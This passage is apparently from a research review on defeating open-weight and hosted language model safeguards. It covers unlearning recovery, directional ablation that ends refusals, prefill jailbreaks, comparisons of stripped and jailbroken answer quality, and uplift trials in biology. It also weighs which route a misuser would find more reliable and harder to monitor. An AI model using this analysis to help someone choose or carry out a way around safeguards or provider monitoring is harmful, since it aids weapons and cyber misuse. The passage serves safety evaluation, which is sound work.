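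The researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out. The models' hazardous knowledge stayed well below that of the unfiltered model, whereas defences added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these defences, circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models because they had none to restore.

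O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a great obstacle in itself, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think the shortage of good training material may matter more. Building WMDP and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect than these harmless substitutes.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. Adding circuit breaking helped, since models with both defences resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

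O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because a model may find and explain papers that a novice would struggle with, and web browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved in biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. This would explain why Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest web text made a model easier to attack. As an alternative to leaving gaps in the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions, perhaps because it taught them what such questions look like.

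These models were small, with far less training than commercial ones and no instruction training. It is unknown whether filtering works as well in a much larger model, which might infer missing facts from related science.

### How much comes back after unlearning

Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a model that already has it, but the knowledge is often still there afterward. Successful unlearning should leave as little to reveal as filtering does.

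To show that a model's knowledge survived unlearning, researchers have to rule out having taught it the material again. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) mainly uses methods that don't change the weights, and when it does use fine-tuning, the training sets are small or unrelated to the hazardous subject. If a model's biology score recovers after training on something else, the biology must have survived the unlearning. The speed of recovery can serve as another check. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained little from long training on hazardous text, so when an unlearned model recovers quickly on similar text, it is more likely to be regaining old knowledge than learning the material anew.

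How much returns varies a great deal:

- *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) gives examples in which an unlearned model produced only uninformative answers to WMDP questions, and a little further training restored answers that an AI judge rated about as highly as the original model's. It also includes examples where the training made no difference.
- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained models that had been through many different unlearning methods. In a model called Zephyr 7B, two methods had cut accuracy on the hazardous questions almost to chance, and retraining raised it again by 27 and 28 percentage points.
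- *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found a smaller recovery. After training on ordinary Wikipedia text, unlearned models remained substantially below the original on biology and cybersecurity questions.

The *TRIAGE* results are the most worrying for developers because, in three of the four models, the unlearning methods that looked best before retraining tended to let the most knowledge return afterwards. Like a refusal, a low score right after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

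A rising score can also be misleading. One crude method had damaged Zephyr so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%, about the same as guessing. Retraining raised its score on hazardous questions by 17 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%. Most of the gain on hazardous questions came from restoring the model's general ability, which only a test of unrelated subjects could have shown.

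## The quality of harmful answers from stripped and jailbroken models

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still answer them badly. Most tests of stripped and jailbroken models measure how often they comply, and far fewer measure the quality of their harmful answers. In the clearest experiment, a stripped model performed about as well as its underlying ability allowed. Jailbreaking the same model can produce better or worse answers than stripping it, depending on the model and the attack. Someone choosing between a hosted model and an open one also has to weigh the greater ability of the best hosted models against the open model's reliability and privacy.

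### Compliance without competence

Computer code is a good subject for testing competence, because researchers can check whether the model did what it was asked. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, gave three sizes of a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, safe programs and asked it to introduce a common flaw that exposes a database to attack. Their aim was to produce training examples for software that detects such flaws. They ran 70 programs through each model three times, before and after directional ablation:

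| Model | Type of program | Refused, original | Succeeded, original | Refused, ablated | Succeeded, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Web applications | 0% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B | Short snippets | 6.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 48.0% |
| 7B | Web applications | 73.3% | 21.7% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 7B | Short snippets | 4.7% | 94.0% | 0% | 89.3% |
| 14B | Web applications | 100% | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |
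| 14B | Short snippets | 100% | 0% | 0% | 96.7% |

Ablation ended almost all refusals in models of every size, but it raised success rates only where refusals had been the obstacle. The largest model's success rate rose from zero to about 90%. The smallest model had rarely refused even before ablation, and its success rate stayed within its normal variation from run to run. It lacked the ability to do the task, and often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code.

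The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show most directly that ablation released an ability the model already had. Before ablation, the model succeeded on about 81% of the web applications it didn't refuse. Afterwards, it refused none and succeeded on 90% of all the applications.

Model size made little difference above 7 billion parameters, probably because this flaw requires only a small change to a program. A harder task might have shown as clear a gap between the two larger models as this one did between them and the smallest.

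Three code-scanning programs checked every result, and two of the researchers inspected each output that any scanner flagged. These checks are better evidence of competence than an AI judge's impression of an answer. But the study covers one kind of flaw, one programming language and one family of models. Carleo and colleagues also rejected any edit that noticeably damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text, so their results don't represent typical edits.

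Young cites a similar pattern in another security test. Removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on the task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### What a "harmful" label measures

Answers to most dangerous requests are harder to check than code, so researchers usually rely on an automatic classifier. In Young's main study, the edited models refused about 32% of harmful prompts, and the classifier labelled 75.1% of their other responses harmful. Roughly half of all the prompts therefore produced a response labelled harmful, whereas counting every non-refusal as harmful would give 68%.

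Even the lower figure is weak evidence that the answers would work, because the classifier doesn't test whether instructions are correct and was often given only the beginning of a response.

Models with similar harmfulness scores can differ in ability. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares three ways of stripping safeguards from a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters: training on example answers, reinforcement learning and abliteration. All three produced models with similar harmfulness scores on a scale from 1 to 5. But training on example answers lowered the models' scores on standard ability tests the most, and it also caused the largest changes in their results on tests of truthfulness, bias and ethics.

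Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure the value of the answers as well in a 2026 pilot of its benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. The testers asked each question without follow-up and varied the stated reason for asking. They judged how much a model added by comparing its response with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time.

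By that standard, almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help. Fifteen models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Only two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, so at least 13 of those 15 still had them.

The two stripped models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These rates don't show whether their answers were better or worse than those the original models gave when they complied. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that safeguards fail in unmodified models than that stripped models give good answers. Two models are also too few to generalise from.

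### The same model, stripped or jailbroken

A direct comparison of answer quality exists for three open-weight models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, studied attacks in which someone other than the model writes the beginning of its reply. These attacks leave the weights alone, so they resemble jailbreaks, although not every hosted service gives users this much control. The researchers compared the attacked models with abliterated versions of the same models on 179 requests, mostly about weapons capable of mass casualties:

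| Model | Requests answered when stripped | Requests answered when jailbroken | Answers the AI judge preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | At least 99% | Jailbroken, in 86.9% of pairs |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | Close to 100% | Stripped, in 85.8% of pairs |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 75% | Stripped, in 92.2% of pairs |

The two middle columns look alike, but the stripped models had five tries at each request, while the jailbroken models had up to 115. A request counts as answered by a jailbroken model if any of 23 kinds of attack succeeded, each in five versions. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best single kind of general attack worked on only about 32% of requests. So, at least with this model, a stripped version is more reliable for someone who doesn't want to keep experimenting.

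The researchers chose the most helpful response from the stripped and jailbroken versions of each model, then used another AI model, GPT-5.2, to judge which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. They repeated each comparison with the order reversed, in case the judge favoured whichever answer came first. The judge strongly preferred the answers from the jailbroken version of gpt-oss-120b and from the stripped versions of both Qwen models.

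The judge's preferences were the opposite of what performance on harmless questions would suggest. The general attacks made gpt-oss-120b answer without its usual reasoning, and almost all of them lowered its MATH-500 score, normally 96.2%, by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The judge still preferred the jailbroken model's harmful answers. Most of the attacks hardly affected the Qwen models' mathematics, but the judge preferred the stripped versions' harmful answers, which were often more detailed.

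Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning, so a model that has become worse at mathematics could still answer them well. The edit may also have damaged the stripped version of gpt-oss-120b. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the smaller gpt-oss model sometimes repeated itself endlessly after ablation, but nobody has established whether the stripped gpt-oss-120b did too.

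Quality also depended on the attack. An attack tailored to gpt-oss-120b reduced the drop in MATH-500 score to 4.8 points and produced longer harmful answers than the general attacks. With an attack tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking, the judge preferred the jailbroken answer in 28.5% of pairs, up from 7.8%.

The researchers call this comparison preliminary. The jailbroken side had many more responses to choose from, which should have improved its best answer. That makes the stripped Qwen models' advantage more convincing and the jailbroken gpt-oss-120b's less so. A more serious problem is that nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so a long, confident but wrong answer could have beaten a short, accurate one.

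### Long tasks and monitoring

For long tasks, stripping and jailbreaking can only be compared across separate studies. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreak attacks lowered a Claude agent's score by an average of 40%, a much larger loss than on short questions. David and Gervais found that a coding model stripped of its safeguards did worse than the original at finding software weaknesses. These experiments used different models and tasks, so the sizes of the two losses can't be meaningfully compared.

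Jailbreaking and stripping probably cause different problems. A jailbroken model can go back to refusing. In several reasoning models that Struppek and colleagues attacked, the harmful material appeared in the chain of thought, but the final answer was often a refusal. Over a long project, the attack has to keep working at every stage, and the model has to process the attack while doing the task. A thoroughly stripped model accepts ordinary instructions throughout, so its user can ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes in plain language.

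A stripped model carries any damage from the edit into every step of a task. It may also make different choices. Fafuła found that edited models became more optimistic about share prices, and concludes that an abliterated model used as an agent is a different decision-maker, not simply the original without its refusals. This could matter more in a long task, where an early decision affects everything that follows.

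Whether a company can monitor someone's use of a model depends on where the model runs. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs no account, and no company can read the conversation or withdraw access, whether they strip the model or jailbreak it. The provider of a hosted model can filter requests, keep records and close accounts.

A filter that rarely blocks a single request can still interrupt a long project. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested got past Anthropic's filters between 92% and 100% of the time. At 92%, 20 requests in a row would all get through only 19% of the time, assuming each request's chance is independent. The user could retry a blocked request, but each block gives the provider another chance to notice.

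The largest open models are harder to run privately. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. If someone rents servers to run it, the provider might notice what they are doing, unless it doesn't care how its servers are used.

### A weaker open model or a stronger hosted one

For someone who wants to misuse AI, the more realistic choice is often between stripping an open-weight model and jailbreaking a hosted one that is more capable to begin with, rather than between two versions of the same model.

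The starting scores in the following illustration are invented. The open model normally scores 70% on a test and loses 1 point when stripped, which is typical of ablation on tests with short answers. The hosted model normally scores 85%. Its three possible losses when jailbroken are percentages of that score and come from Zhu and colleagues' measurements: 2% for the strongest automated attack on their most capable model, 7.7% for the average attack on the same model, and 33.1% for the average attack on their least capable model.

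| Model | Normal score | Loss | Score without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, stripped | 70% | 1 point | 69.0% |
| Hosted model, strongest attack | 85% | 2% of its score | 83.3% |
| Hosted model, average attack | 85% | 7.7% of its score | 78.5% |
| Hosted model, costly attack | 85% | 33.1% of its score | 56.9% |

After the average jailbreak, the hosted model still scores 9.5 points higher than the stripped open model, although it lost 6.5 points and the open model lost only 1. On accuracy alone, the hosted model would be worth jailbreaking if its normal score were above about 74.8%, less than 5 points above the open model's. The attack that does more damage to accuracy removes the hosted model's entire lead.

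A stripped open model can be more dangerous than a more accurate hosted model if it answers dangerous requests more reliably. Suppose the stripped model answers 95% of dangerous requests, and the average attack gets an answer from the hosted model half the time. Multiplying these rates by each model's accuracy gives an effective dangerous capability of 0.66 for the stripped model and 0.39 for the hosted one.

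The losses in the example come from harmless questions with short answers. Both methods tend to reduce performance more when a task needs long reasoning, though not necessarily by the same amount. The example therefore shows how to make the comparison, but not which choice is better for a real weapon or cyber attack.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag about four months behind the leading models. If that holds, in about four months a stripped open model should be able to do tasks that only the best hosted models can do today. Until then, someone who needs that level of ability for misuse has to get past a hosted model's safeguards. Afterwards they can use the open model, with less risk of detection.

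An average attack seems to set a strong model back by a similar amount. Under attack, Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored within a few points of the previous version's normal performance on four of Zhu and colleagues' five tests. The comparison is loose because the previous version ran without maximum effort. But it suggests that the newest hosted model, when jailbroken, and the newest open model, when stripped, could have broadly similar abilities on such tests.

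A general estimate of the lag may be wrong for a particular danger. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 on a simulated cyber attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, and removing its refusals would not help an attacker who needed to get further than the model is able to.

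For many purposes, a misuser would not need the stronger model's extra ability. Carleo and colleagues' models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did almost equally well once neither refused. If two models can both do what a misuser wants, the better choice is the one that is cheaper, more reliable and harder to monitor, which will often be the stripped open model.

### Trials with people

The risk from a model's answers depends on what people can do with them, which benchmarks don't measure. Uplift trials measure this by giving some participants access to AI models and comparing them with others who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial run in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025.

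The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet.

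Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. But so few people succeeded that the results are also consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or making it 2.6 times as high.

The models look somewhat more helpful when partial progress is counted. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis planned after the trial combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped a little, but the trial doesn't establish that they did.

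Refusals don't seem to have been the main problem. Participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in a DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Removing safeguards would not have corrected those mistakes. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it showed them how to handle equipment.

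The trial measured how much hosted models with fewer safeguards than usual helped novices. It did not test stripped models, because the models ran without external filters but kept their trained refusals. It also did not include a group that used jailbreaks. The models were considerably less capable than today's.

A second study found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts working without AI on four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

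The two results are compatible. Choosing correct statements about a laboratory procedure is the sort of task that language models do well, and it requires no skill with equipment. Zhang and colleagues also had a smaller and less typical group of participants. Some of the 57 had already tested language models or written prompts for them, so they may have been better than most people at getting useful answers.

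Safeguards were active in this study, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. The safeguards may have been weak, or the participants' questions may have had legitimate uses and so rarely triggered them. Either way, using a stripped model would have spared these participants few refusals, so the study can't show how much stripping or jailbreaking would help someone whose requests are openly dangerous.

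Neither study compares people using a stripped model with people using a jailbroken one, and the choice could affect novices more than benchmark scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Ease of use may therefore matter more to a novice than a few points of lost accuracy. A stripped model can be asked questions in plain language, while a jailbreak may have to be maintained through a long conversation by someone who can't tell when the answers have started to go wrong.
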